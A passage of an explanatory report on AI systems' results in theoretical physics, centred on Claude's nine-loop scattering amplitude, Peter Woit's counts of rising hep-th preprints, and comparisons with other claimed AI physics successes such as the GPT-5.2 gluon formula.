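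Dixon's overall verdict is more restrained. He called it a great victory that LLMs can carry out the complicated recipes physicists give them and organise the computation. He said the moment that would really affect people will come when an LLM proposes new physical principles before humans do. Both he and von Hippel therefore see Claude's achievement as following a difficult recipe well. Dixon had less reason than von Hippel to play this down, since the recipe was his, but he did not claim that Claude had done anything more.

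### Song He's group in Beijing

Song He works at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is known for the Cachazo–He–Yuan formula, a way of writing amplitudes without Feynman diagrams. He, Jing Jirong and Li Xiang posted data on Zenodo for the six-particle amplitude from two to nine loops, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. 新智元 calls the data the amplitude's "core skeleton", and von Hippel writes that the group had "most of the result". The missing part is probably the step from the symbol to the complete function, because the group's earlier work was on symbols.

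In November 2025, He, Jiang and colleagues had already used the bootstrap on the amplitude for seven particles, in *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences*. That amplitude has an alphabet of 42 letters, compared with nine for six particles. A five-loop word has ten letters, so there are 42¹⁰ possible words, or about 17 quadrillion, compared with 150 quadrillion for six particles at nine loops. The physical rules remove most words in both cases, so the comparison is rough, but the group clearly had experience with calculations of this kind and size.

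Von Hippel's blog 4gravitons and the Chinese outlet 新智元 both describe the Chinese team's calculation as human work with AI help in one part. Von Hippel writes that the team had "a much smaller amount of AI assistance" than Anthropic. 新智元 cites Dixon, who said that GPT-6 worked out some of the constraints while people built the overall framework, and von Hippel, who said that GPT-6 only assisted. Only the heading above that text suggests a larger role for AI, giving the impression that the team reached nine loops by relying on GPT-6.

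Who was first depends on whether publishing or finishing the calculation counts. Song He's group published first, but Dixon already had Claude's answer on 1 September, so Claude cannot have copied data that appeared on 17 September. It is less clear when the group finished its own calculation. Dixon joked that people seemed to enjoy telling him they had done nine loops, and that he had now been scooped twice, once by a machine and once by humans with a machine.

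The second group, three physicists in Beijing, makes it much easier to check that the result is correct. A mistake in both of Claude's routes could escape notice only if they had made it too. Anyone can compare the two sets of files where they overlap, and agreement there would be stronger evidence than the agreement between Claude's routes.

After August 2023 nobody published a nine-loop result for three years, and then two groups had one within weeks of each other. If each had finished at a random time in those 37 months, there would have been about a 5% chance of their finishing less than a month apart. So something had probably changed for both of them. Both had LLMs that did not exist in 2023. Volovich's talk in June and von Hippel's challenge in August had also drawn attention to the problem, but it is unclear whether either influenced the Beijing group.

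Neither group seems to have needed a new physical idea. The amount of careful work had held people back, and perhaps also the belief that the computation would be too large. This supports von Hippel's judgement that the problem was easier than he had thought. Claude's part was still not trivial, because very few groups could have done what He's did. Anthropic's two physicists obtained the result with a model that anyone could soon pay to use, apparently without contributing this expertise themselves.

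### Whether to ask the specialists first

Anthropic contacted Dixon only after Claude had solved the problem, which made von Hippel unhappy. He wrote on 4gravitons that AI companies had mostly talked to an academic before trying to solve a problem, as OpenAI had for an amplitudes paper he discussed in March. He expected the same this time and was "more than a little blindsided". He felt lucky that Dixon did not seem angry with him, and thought anger would have been understandable.

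Some arguments support what Anthropic did. Physicists do not usually ask their rivals for permission, and by Dixon's account Song He's group also came to him when it already had a result. Von Hippel had publicly challenged AI companies, and Dixon had issued his own challenge in April. Talking to Dixon early might also have spoiled the test, because if he had given advice, nobody could have said afterwards how much of the success was Claude's. Anthropic did approach him before it published, then waited more than three weeks, which gave him time to check the answer and comment on it.

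But a rival research group needs months or years to catch up, and colleagues usually hear about its plans at conferences. Claude needed a few days and a few thousand dollars, so a company with a model like it could overtake many projects before the people working on them knew that anyone was interested. An established professor can recover from losing a record, but a doctoral student who has spent two years on a calculation may lose a thesis. Cranmer's post shows that a group was already working towards this result, even if its members took the news well.

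Asking first can also save the company wasted effort. Dixon's April slides gave the record for the next simplest arrangement of spins as seven loops, with a note that part of the work was still to appear. Someone who relied on the 2019 paper would think the record was six, and a short message to Dixon would have kept them from pursuing a result he already had.

Another reason is the time it takes to check a result. Claude's run took days, but Dixon needed two weeks to verify the answer, and few other people could have done it. If AI companies produce many such results and approach specialists only at the end, the specialists will have to choose between checking them and doing their own research. Von Hippel asked Anthropic to contact a scientist before trying his other problems, which would at least let the specialist decide in advance whether to do the checking. The specialist would not have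 to help with the calculation, so the company could still find out what its model can do alone.

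## Peter Woit's blog and the rise in theoretical physics preprints

Dixon needed two weeks to check a single result. By then theoretical physicists also had far more papers to read than a year earlier, and Peter Woit had been counting them. Woit teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has criticised string theory for more than twenty years in a book and a blog, both called Not Even Wrong. His counts cover hep-th, the section of arXiv for theoretical high-energy physics, where string theorists and amplitudes researchers post their work.

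Woit had a low opinion of hep-th long before AI was involved. In *HEP-TH and AI*, a post from August 2026, he told a reader that fundamental theoretical physics largely collapsed after the 1970s, when experiments stopped showing theorists how to improve their theory. He also pursues his own ideas, based on mathematical objects called twistors, so he is something of a rival as well as a critic. This background matters little for his numbers, because anybody can repeat his searches, but it matters more for his opinion of the papers.

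### A doubling that disappeared

In February 2026 Woit searched arXiv for hep-th papers from the previous two and a half months and from the same dates in earlier years. He reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) that the number of papers had nearly doubled. He had half expected this, having speculated for some time about AI agents that could write papers as good as the typical ones in hep-th, which he thought would not take much. He warned that his data were very limited and asked readers to explain if the numbers "don't mean what it looks like they mean".

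A reader named Jerry Ling pointed out that Woit had searched arXiv by the date of each paper's most recent version, so a paper from 2020 that was revised in December 2025 counted as a paper from December 2025. Woit repeated the search by date of first submission and put the new numbers at the top of his post.

| Period | By latest version | By first submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (+53%) | 815 to 855 (+5%) |
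| January 2025 to January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (+73%) | 544 to 617 (+13%) |
| First half of February, 2025 to 2026 | 333 to 581 (+74%) | 276 to 311 (+13%) |

Physicists revise papers every year, but revisions inflated the counts for the newest months more than those for earlier ones. The search counts each paper only once, so a paper posted in January 2025 and revised in July no longer appears in January. When Woit looked in February 2026, most papers posted that January still appeared there, because their authors had not had time to revise them. The newest months had therefore gained old papers and lost hardly any new ones.

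Fowlie, a physicist who had followed the discussion on Woit's blog, tested this with a short simulation (Fowlie 2026). He assumed about 250 new papers every month for five years, each revised about six months later. An old month then contains about 250 papers, all of them revised versions of earlier work. The latest month contains about 250 revised papers and 250 new ones, so it appears twice as large even though the number of new papers per month is constant. The month half a year before the end still contains about 350 papers, which would explain why Woit's December figure was also too high.

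Philip Chang, who had been discussing the post with Ling, gave the question to Claude Code. Chang writes in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* that it confirmed Woit's original numbers within minutes, apart from one that was off by two. When he told it to use the date of first submission, the doubling largely disappeared. He then had it go back to 2018 and add three other sections of arXiv, and the whole job took about ten minutes.

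Claude Code was less reliable at explaining what it had counted. Fowlie writes that it declared the surge in revisions to be real and speculated that authors were using AI to revise their papers. His simulation produces the same surge without any AI, so the surge is not evidence of AI use. Woit and Claude Code had made much the same mistake, since each saw a pattern produced by the search and concluded that physicists had changed how they work.

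### From 13% to 49%

The corrected figures still showed growth of about 13% in January and early February. Woit called this a two-to-three-sigma signal, meaning two to three times the size of a typical random fluctuation, and predicted it would reach five sigma by the end of the year if the effect was real.

His estimate is easy to check. If papers arrive independently, a count of N papers typically varies by about √N, and the difference between two counts by about the square root of their sum. For the two periods together, the count rose from 820 to 928:

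(928 − 820) / √(928 + 820) ≈ 2.6

But Woit's figures contain an earlier jump of the same size. The count for the first half of February rose from 221 in 2023 to 280 in 2024, which is also a difference of 2.6 standard deviations, and few people would attribute that rise to AI agents. So in February 2026 there was little reason yet to think anything unusual had happened.

By August, hep-th had received about a third more papers over the past three months than in the same months of previous years, according to a program Woit had ChatGPT write. This time he counted papers by first submission and left out those whose primary section was not hep-th. He later added August, which was up 49% on the year before. If August 2025 had about 550 papers, a 49% rise means about 270 more, or about seven sigma by the same formula. Random variation is no longer a plausible explanation, and the rise met Woit's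 five-sigma test months early.

Hossenfelder, a physicist who also writes and makes videos about the field, had suggested two other possible causes under the February post. arXiv has changed its rules on who may submit and what its moderators accept, and the number of scientists keeps growing, especially in China. Woit replied that such effects act more slowly, and his figures support him on the growth in scientists. January submissions rose from 510 in 2022 to 544 in 2025, about 2% a year. At that rate, a 49% increase would take about twenty years. A rule change could act faster, but it would have to be large, and nobody in the discussion identified one that fits.

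Von Hippel joined the August discussion under the name of his blog, 4gravitons. He pointed to a month-by-month analysis posted on X, which he thought showed a takeoff between April and May. He had offered the story to a few publications, but none took it. If he read the plots correctly, the small increase in January and the large one in summer may be separate, and the second began quite suddenly.

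On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap in response to AI.

### Who or what wrote the extra papers

In September, Woit wrote that the increase was "clearly due to LLM use", but his counts don't establish that. He had not tried to count papers that acknowledge using AI, and a quick look through the submissions turned up relatively few that advertised relying on it.

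The small number of acknowledgements is weak evidence either way, because someone who lets an LLM write a whole paper has good reasons to keep quiet about it, and someone who uses one to correct English may not think it worth mentioning. With a 49% increase, about a third of the August papers (49 of every 149) were additional ones. The share written with some help from AI could be much larger, because many physicists who would have published anyway now use it too.

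*The rising tide pt1* (2026), a blog post from June, tries to measure the connection more directly in quant-ph, arXiv's quantum physics section. It compares the number of submissions above the historical trend with the number of abstracts that a detection program classifies as entirely AI-written. Both rise sharply after 2024. Woit's counts lack this kind of evidence, though the two increases could have different causes, and the result depends on the detector. In February, Woit tried a detector on two paragraphs of a hep-th paper that had already appeared in Nuclear Physics B, and it put the chance of AI authorship at 84% and 87%. The physicist Alessandro Strumia objected that many authors use AI only to improve their grammar, which could produce the same reading.

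Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, told Data & Society, an American research institute, that the surge in papers across the whole server came mainly from new submitters who had learned within minutes how to produce something that looked like a research paper. He said rejection rates had also climbed sharply since 2023. If rejection rates have risen in hep-th too, Woit's counts understate what physicists and others are submitting, because he can see only the papers that moderators let through.

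Ginsparg was describing arXiv as a whole, and he made his remarks before the takeoff in hep-th. He also spoke about the flood of papers at the June conference for Dixon, and a reader of Woit's blog who mentioned the talk thought the problem was worse in computer science than in physics. Established physicists have also sped up. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that LLMs have greatly accelerated many physicists' calculations and led to "an explosion of new papers". One of these physicists, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, keeps AI agents running day and night.

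Woit is therefore probably right about the cause. The increase is too large and too sudden for the usual explanations, and it came when many physicists were adopting these tools. But "clearly" is too strong, given that he had made a confident-looking mistake with the same data seven months earlier. To settle the matter, someone could check whether the people who wrote the additional papers had posted to hep-th before, and ask a sample of them how they worked.

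### Whether the papers are any good

After what he called a quick look at the August submissions, Woit wrote that he saw no evidence of better or more interesting articles, "rather the opposite". He did not say how many papers he had opened. In a comment under an earlier post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*, he had predicted that AI would "finish off the field for good" rather than teach it to tell worthless work from worthwhile.

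Kevin Zhou, who works in the neighbouring section hep-ph, where theorists stay closer to experiments, gives more specific evidence. In the February discussion he said that he tries to skim every paper in his own small specialty. He saw the first obviously AI-generated one there in late 2024, and during 2025 the rate rose from one a month to one a week. He kept them in a folder until he gave up in 2026. He said the papers became more fluent about why their ideas mattered, but lacked logic in the middle, where the justification should have been. Zhou also reported a steep rise in hep-ph submissions, which very likely came from the same faulty search as Woit's, but his observations about his own specialty don't depend on that search.

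Before he noticed the numbers, he noticed that his local journal club had trouble finding papers worth discussing. Dilution could explain part of this. If ten papers in a hundred are interesting and 49 dull ones are added, the reader still has ten good papers, but they are now about one in fifteen instead of one in ten, and finding them takes about 50% longer. The field could be producing as much good work as before and still feel worse to anyone trying to keep up.

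In Woit's most vivid example, from July, somebody used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and announced it on Twitter at 2:19 UTC. At 15:09 the same day, an author submitted a hep-th paper claiming to derive interesting consequences for quantum field theory. In the text, the author acknowledged using AI. Woit considered the paper completely worthless, but he was also criticizing other papers when he added that it was "not obviously distinguishable from many other things on hep-th".

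Another of his examples was wrong. In August he quoted a press release from King's College London announcing that AI had finally made string theory testable, and concluded that AI agents can evidently produce papers designed for outrageous publicity. David Marsh, who co-wrote the paper, replied that no AI agent had written it. The "AI" was a machine-learning technique that speeds up a standard statistical calculation. Marsh also said that Woit and Hossenfelder had fallen for his bait. Woit thanked him for the clarification but left the claim about AI agents in the post.

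Woit contrasted this with mathematics, where he said in early September that people were getting "a lot of striking new results" with the same tools. An anonymous reader who had been talking to mathematicians disputed his favorable view of AI's effect on their field. The reader wrote that mathematicians felt a sense of crisis because work on conjectures had always led to better tools and deeper understanding, and AI companies were settling conjectures without providing that understanding.

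Woit largely accepted this. He replied that mathematics faced a huge challenge and might not stay healthy, while theoretical physics could even be better off, since a field that has already collapsed cannot get much worse. In October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, he called the event a "slopocalypse" and made the anonymous reader's argument himself. His contrast between the fields is therefore best read as one about results, since mathematicians were getting theorems that a computer or an expert could verify and he saw nothing comparable in hep-th.

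### What physicists told him

In August, Woit had asked for examples of serious advances from AI tools and for reports from people in hep-th. The replies under *HEP-TH and AI* describe few advances but a good deal of practical experience.

The first to answer, signing as Zohar, found AI extremely useful for numerical work and said it was substantially speeding up a current project, but he had not seen it produce a deep thought. He thought it better not to consult an LLM at all when a problem involved some conceptual confusion, because in 99% of cases it would waste a colossal amount of time.

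Emil Martinec, a string theorist at the University of Chicago, had been using Claude for a few weeks. It let him use numerical methods, which he had avoided for years because doing them well took more effort than he wanted to put in. He half-joked that Claude made algebra mistakes ten times faster than he did, but that speed let him explore many possibilities and keep the promising ones. He also said it had no physical intuition and got lost in long chains of inference. Before letting it start, he had it read the background material, restate the problem and propose a plan, which he then revised with it. He corrected its course at every stage. He expected the field to see more uninspired and possibly wrong work, and hoped AI would help sort through it.

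Chethan Krishnan used AI to write first drafts of sections and then edited them heavily, which he considered little more than fast word processing. He credited it instead with helping him learn subjects outside his expertise, because he used to drop ideas that led too far from what he knew. A commenter named Moshe agreed, writing that an LLM could turn a highly mathematical subject into explicit examples, so people no longer had to become insiders before they could start exploring it. Woit had the same experience when he asked about twistors.

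The anonymous reader who had objected to Woit's view of mathematics also warned that ChatGPT's explanations seemed knowledgeable on subjects the reader did not understand and rather shallow on those the reader knew well. Since only an expert notices the shallowness, a physicist who is delighted with an AI's introduction to a new field may be the wrong person to judge it. Krishnan would presumably answer that he relies on AI only at the start. He wrote that it becomes less useful near the frontier of a subject, but that by then he can manage alone.

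These are a handful of volunteers on one blog, and people who find a tool useless are less likely to write about it. Still, they agree on a fairly specific point, that AI helps with calculation and learning but does not supply ideas. The nine-loop result, which none of them knew about, fits this well because it is an enormous calculation that follows published instructions.

The nine-loop calculation fits Martinec's remark about long chains of inference less well, because Claude worked for days with very little guidance. The difference may be that this problem let Claude check its own work against known limits, whereas Martinec had to supply the corrections in his own research. The models were also improving, and Moshe had warned that any assessment of their strengths and failures would be out of date within weeks.

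### Woit on nine loops

Woit reported the result on the day of the announcement, in a post called *Some HEP-TH News*. He said he had heard of few significant new results from LLMs, quoted von Hippel's challenge, and described how Anthropic had met it. He then turned to a Quanta article about quantum gravity, which annoyed him more.

In a few sentences on the result, Woit wrote that Claude apparently had no new method and "just used known calculational methods" for an extremely complex sort of calculation, and that the answer has no practical application. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who has done much to promote the study of amplitudes, has always argued that such calculations may inspire a new definition of the theory in terms of geometrical objects. Woit wrote that he had no idea whether the nine-loop result would help with that.

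This is mild for a critic with Woit's record. He kept to what he could judge, when he could easily have called the amplitude one more meaningless computation in a theory that does not describe nature. He later called OpenAI's October result on Yang-Mills theory a publicity stunt. Von Hippel and Dixon, who know the calculation firsthand, agree with him that the recipe was old. He does not discuss the form-factor route, where Claude had to do more than follow the recipe.

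His summary also says that the physicists at Anthropic first asked Claude which problem on von Hippel's list it was most likely to be able to solve, then gave it the one it picked. Choosing well is a useful ability, and any sensible researcher does the same, but this is another reason not to expect equal success on the rest of the list.

Woit used the word "supposedly" when he reported that a single prompt had been enough. Two weeks earlier, in *A Modest Proposal*, he had argued that mathematicians should demand a detailed account of how AI companies obtain their results, including the agents, the training data, the prompts and the dates. That post was about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, and he did not apply its argument to the nine-loop result. Anthropic would have partly met his demand, since it disclosed the model, two of the prompts and the approximate cost, but not the logs.

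One commenter, Andrew, objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a computer-checkable proof is already more reproducible than most research. Woit replied that he wanted other researchers to learn how to use the tools and was not concerned with reproducibility. He also thought the community might treat a result differently if somebody got it by typing "solve problem X", which is almost exactly what the first nine-loop prompt was.

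He ended his discussion of the amplitude by asking whether such tools would help specialists find new methods and insights, or make them replaceable by "any button-presser with a couple thousand dollars and no expertise". The people using Claude did not seem to need much expertise to produce the answer, but anyone who wanted more than Claude's own checks still needed expertise to know whether to believe it, which is why Anthropic went to Dixon. The amateurs who wrote to von Hippel in October had access to such tools but could not tell whether the results were right.

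Woit never said whether the nine-loop result was the serious advance he had asked for. It was one by an ordinary standard, since specialists had wanted the answer and can use it in their own work. It also resembles the mathematical successes that Woit had contrasted with hep-th, because an expert can check it almost as strictly as a proof. Woit's own standard is whether a result brings new understanding of fundamental physics, and it is too early to say whether this one does. Much depends on whether someone finds an unexpected structure in the amplitude's billions of terms.

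He set out that standard more fully in early October, in *AI and Chiral Fermions*. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, had used GPT-6 Astra to write a 123-page paper on a fifty-year-old problem. Physicists can calculate the strong force by replacing space and time with a grid of points, but nobody has a satisfactory version for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. The paper extends a method that Martin Lüscher worked out in 1998 for a simpler case.

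Woit, who had not tried to follow the details, found the collaboration very interesting but the advance modest. He was intrigued that Craig had used AI to work outside his usual expertise, with Astra supplying rigorous proofs as a mathematician would. But other researchers had largely abandoned the approach as unpromising, and Woit doubted that AI would achieve anything interesting by continuing work that had "stalled for good reason". That objection does not apply to the nine-loop calculation, because the method had still been working at eight loops.

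## Ethan Siegel's claim of a first meaningful success

Woit left open whether nine loops was the serious advance he had asked for. Ethan Siegel, an astrophysicist who writes the column "Starts With a Bang" for the online magazine Big Think, was apparently more definite. *Yapay zeka teorik fizikte ilk anlamlı başarısına imza attı* ("AI has achieved its first meaningful success in theoretical physics", 2026), a short item in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, summarises his article. Sabah published the item on 30 September, so Siegel's article came out within five days of Anthropic's announcement.

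Sabah credits Siegel with reporting that an LLM-based system had completed a nine-loop calculation beyond human reach. The words "first" and "meaningful" appear only in the headline, without quotation marks, so they may be Siegel's or the Turkish editor's. Anyone retelling the story could also easily have picked up "meaningful" from von Hippel's August challenge on 4gravitons.

Von Hippel explained what he meant by "meaningful", but a headline has no room for the definition, and the claim depends on it. Several earlier results meet a low standard, so the claim is true only if the standard is high enough to exclude every earlier result but low enough to include the nine-loop one.

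### Siegel's earlier view

Siegel had written about LLMs and physics before. On 30 July 2025, Big Think published a column of his about "armchair physicists", amateurs who believe they have made advances in physics by talking to a chatbot. *Marble Physics*, an issue of the article-recommendation newsletter The Browser, lists the column as "Against 'Vibe Physics'". According to the newsletter's summary, Siegel considered this belief "completely delusional" and a dangerous example of how AI slop can fool smart, well-meaning people. He argued that companies design general-purpose LLMs to conceal their limitations, and that these models struggle to derive universal laws from patchy data.

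Siegel could believe all of this and still admire the nine-loop result. Claude solved exact equations rather than deriving a law from patchy data, and Dixon could test the answer, so nobody had to trust a chatbot's confident tone. The amateurs who wrote to von Hippel in October were doing what Siegel had warned against, though with better models.

The result counts against a broader version of Siegel's argument, that a general-purpose LLM can't do useful work at the frontier of physics, because Fable 5.1 is a general-purpose model that anyone can pay to use. But the summary of the 2025 column does not include that broader claim, so there is little reason to say that Siegel changed his mind.

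### An idea from GPT-5

In December 2025, Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced a different kind of first, a paper whose main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and which Physics Letters B had accepted after peer review. He discussed the paper in *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of his podcast (Hsu, 2025).

The paper is about changing quantum mechanics so that the rule by which a system evolves depends on the state the system is in. In the ordinary theory, the rule is the same for every state. Relativity makes such changes difficult. If two events are too far apart for light to travel between them, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which happened first, so a theory has to give the same result in either order. In the 1940s Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger put quantum theory in a form that turns this requirement into an equation:

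H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x) = 0

Here H(x) and H(y) are the operators that drive change at two distant places, x and y. If these operators also depend on the state, a change at y alters H(x), which adds terms to the equation. Hsu's paper applies this test, called an integrability condition, to theories with state-dependent operators.

A toy case shows how a rule can fail. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, a at one place and b at another. An event at the first place replaces a with a + b, and an event at the second doubles b. Starting from (1, 1), the first event followed by the second gives (2, 1) and then (2, 2). The opposite order gives (1, 2) and then (3, 2). Because the outcome depends on the order, the rule is incompatible with relativity. It fails because it lets a change at one place depend on a number far away. The rule is still linear, like those quantum mechanics already uses, so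 anyone who applies such a test has to be careful about what a failure proves.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who also works on modifications of quantum theory, criticised the paper as faulty physics made to look convincing. Journal acceptance does not settle such a dispute, because referees mostly judge whether an argument looks sound and interesting. They seldom have a check comparable to the thousands of numerical tests that a nine-loop amplitude must pass.

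Hsu compared the models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague", which is a fair description of a source whose ideas somebody else must check. His paper has a good claim to be first if an AI only has to supply the central idea of a published article, but Oppenheim's objection leaves that claim in doubt if specialists in the subject also have to accept the idea.

### A formula from GPT-5.2

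In February 2026 OpenAI announced a result in von Hippel's old field in a post titled "GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics". In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys found that title rather bold. Krys usually hesitates to comment on AI in science because physicists specialise so narrowly during their doctorates that few can judge work outside their own area.

The result is about gluons colliding at tree level, the lowest order of approximation, which has no loops. A gluon can spin in one of two ways relative to its motion, labeled plus and minus. Physicists had long assumed that the tree-level amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus. According to SuperDataScience's *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs*, four physicists suspected that this assumption was too strong. They had noticed that the usual argument fails if the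 momenta line up in a special way, called the half-collinear regime.

They confirmed their suspicion by hand for four or five gluons. But when they looked for a formula for any number of gluons, the expressions grew to dozens of terms, and after about a year the physicists were stuck. One of the four, Alexandru Lupsasca, had recently joined OpenAI and invited the others to try the problem on its models. According to Harvard Gazette (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula, and another OpenAI system, which the article calls Super Chat, proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution and checking it by hand.

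The proof matters because a pattern in a few small cases can be misleading. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 that the doubling suggests. GPT-5.2's formula came from a similarly short list of cases, although those cases contained far more structure than five whole numbers.

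In a roundup that month, Anthropic (2026) assessed its competitor's result and noted that people had found the problem and the special regime, while GPT-5.2 had simplified their expressions and guessed the general formula. Anthropic called GPT-5.2's contribution "pattern recognition over structured symbolic output", useful but different from "the conceptual leap of knowing where to look". It added that the main discovery, that the amplitude is not zero, would have been interesting even without the formula.

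Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the result down, but its description of who did what agrees with SuperDataScience's. The proof was more than pattern recognition, though. Anthropic's own result in September did not go further by the standard it applied to OpenAI in February. Specialists had chosen the nine-loop problem and invented the method, so Claude did not have to know where to look either.

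The phrase "the first significant discovery" appeared in the Harvard Gazette seven months before the headline in Sabah. But Andrew Strominger of Harvard, a co-author of the paper, said the specific findings would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics". Two other co-authors, Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, a vice president, worked for OpenAI, so this announcement also came from people with a stake in it.

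Von Hippel apparently thought less of the gluon formula. On 4gravitons he dismissed earlier AI results as student-level without saying which ones, but he probably included the formula, since it was the best known of them in amplitudes. That seems harsh for a problem that had held up four experienced physicists for a year. He may have been thinking of the size of the task, since a good student with the right insight can find a formula but can't simply calculate nine loops.

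### Claude under supervision

Anthropic had also published an earlier physics result with Claude, which Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, described in a March 2026 guest post, *vibe physics*. Schwartz applied that expression, which Siegel used with scorn, to work supervised by an expert.

Schwartz's problem comes from collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons. A number called the C-parameter measures how widely the outgoing particles spread. It is 0 when they fly off in two opposite directions and 1 when they spread out evenly. With three outgoing particles it can reach at most 0.75, and higher values require a fourth. The calculated curve therefore has a kink at 0.75, called the "Sudakov shoulder", where the usual approximation gives nonsense.

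It fails there because each further order brings in more powers of the logarithm of the distance from the kink. Leaving aside exact coefficients, each new term is roughly the previous one multiplied by

(α/π) × (ln d)²

where α is the strength of the strong force and d is the distance from 0.75. With α/π ≈ 0.04 and d = 0.01, this is 0.04 × 21, or about 0.8. The terms hardly shrink, so stopping after two or three of them is useless. Physicists instead work out the pattern of the largest terms and add them up at every order at once, which they call resummation.

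Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself. The physics was understood in principle but lacked a careful and complete treatment. He wrote on Anthropic's website that his dream was to ask for the whole paper in one prompt. The paper instead took 110 drafts under close supervision, and he needed his own expertise to recognise what was wrong with them.

The dream came much closer to reality in September, when a one-sentence request started the nine-loop run. This was partly because the model was better, but there are also fewer ways to test a resummation than an amplitude, and an incorrect resummation can still produce a smooth, plausible curve.

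Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reported on a session at the American Physical Society's March meeting in Denver, where young physicists had come for career advice. Schwartz told them, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." Others there disagreed. Schwartz's own calculation does not prove his prediction, since he had picked something he could already do, but the nine-loop run half a year later is the kind of improvement he expected.

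### A decade-old problem

Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disordered systems, and a colleague also used Claude to solve a problem that had been open for about ten years. Their result makes it harder to call nine loops the first meaningful success. Physicists had stated the problem long before an LLM could attempt it, so nobody could have tailored it to one, and a theorist of Parisi's standing wanted the answer.

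The case shows less about what an AI can do alone, because Parisi is an ideal supervisor who can tell a promising step from a mistaken one in a subject he helped to create. A success with Claude's help is still a success for theoretical physics, but he and his colleague deserve a share of the credit. The two Anthropic physicists never claimed such a share for the nine-loop amplitude.

### How the results compare

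Three of the earlier results compare with nine loops as follows.

| Result | Stated in advance | Human part in the work | Check | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's paper, GPT-5 | No, the idea came from the model | Hsu turned the idea into a paper | Journal referees; Oppenheim disputes the physics | A small group interested in modified quantum theory |
| Gluon formula, GPT-5.2 | By its authors, who were stuck | Found the problem and solved the small cases | A proof by a second AI system and a week of checks by hand | Its authors and a few specialists |
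| Schwartz's resummation, Claude | By Schwartz, who chose it as a test | Close supervision through 110 drafts | Schwartz himself | Specialists in collider physics |
| Nine loops, Claude | Publicly, in June and August | One opening request, then few messages | Two routes, then Dixon | The group that held the record and a rival group |

A public target matters because people tend to publicise successes and forget failures. Suppose physicists try an LLM on 50 open problems and it has a 2% chance of solving each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and that success will look impressive to anyone who never hears about the other attempts. Volovich and von Hippel had named nine loops before Claude tried it, which removes most of this worry but not all of it, because von Hippel's list had several entries and Anthropic needed to solve only one.

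Human guidance is harder to compare than the table suggests. Claude had very little help during the nine-loop run, but it had twelve years of published instructions to follow. GPT-5.2 had much more help with the gluons because its users gave it a half-solved problem, but nobody could give it instructions for the last step. The nine-loop result is therefore better evidence that an AI can work for days on its own, while the gluon formula better supports the claim that an AI can find something its users had missed.

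The nine-loop result also had the strictest outside check, by Dixon, who had no part in the calculation. Schwartz and the gluon authors were checking their own papers. They are experts and had every reason to avoid an embarrassing mistake, but people often overlook errors in work they have spent months on.

Two groups pursued the nine-loop answer, which is good evidence that specialists wanted it and weaker evidence that their interest was justified. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit complains about a Harvard conference celebrating 25 years of the Randall–Sundrum models, theories with extra dimensions that he considers heavily overhyped. Physicists wanted papers on those models too, and Woit thinks they were mistaken.

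### Which meanings make the claim true

Siegel's claim is almost automatically true under von Hippel's August definition, because von Hippel gave nine loops as an example and dismissed all earlier AI results in the field. But he was talking about scattering amplitudes, and the headline in Sabah extends the claim to all of theoretical physics. His definition does not exclude Hsu's and Parisi's results, because they are outside amplitudes.

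The headline also holds under a more general definition, by which a result counts as meaningful if specialists had publicly asked for it, an AI did nearly all the work once it had the task, and an independent expert confirmed the answer. Of the results in the table, only nine loops meets all three conditions. Parisi's falls short on the second because he and his colleague did the work with Claude. This is probably the best case for the headline, and it is a substantial one because the conditions together exclude most of the ways an AI result can look better than it is. Even so, they fit nine loops suspiciously well, and someone listing conditions before September might have asked for a new idea instead of near-complete independence.

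If a meaningful success is any result physicists wanted and could not get without AI, the claim is false, because the gluon team had been stuck for a year and Parisi's problem had been open for ten. The Beijing group also weakens the claim, because it published a nine-loop result before Claude's, with some help from GPT-6.

The claim also fails if "meaningful" requires a new concept or principle, because the nine-loop result contains neither. In a comment below 张's article, the editor makes the same point to Chinese readers, describing AI as a strong partner that has found no new physics and does not yet pose new questions or create new models. Of these results, only Hsu's paper aims at a new idea from the machine, and its physics is in dispute. Von Hippel's own phrase, "a significant next step in an ongoing research program", claims less than Sabah's headline and is easier to defend.

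The nine-loop amplitude can't be used to make predictions to compare with experimental data, because it belongs to a theory that does not describe nature. A reader outside physics might still take "meaningful" to mean that the result describes the real world, and Sabah encourages this reading by writing that the development will let physicists make such predictions more precisely. Schwartz's calculation, which came out six months earlier, can be compared with data because experiments have measured the C-parameter.

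According to Sabah, researchers hope that loops in quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of light and electrons, will come next. QED does describe nature, but another record there might matter less than it sounds. Its most precise prediction, the strength of the electron's magnetism, is a series in powers of α/π, where α now stands for the strength of the electromagnetic force and α/π is about 0.0023. Physicists have calculated five loops. The sixth term would contain

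(α/π)⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

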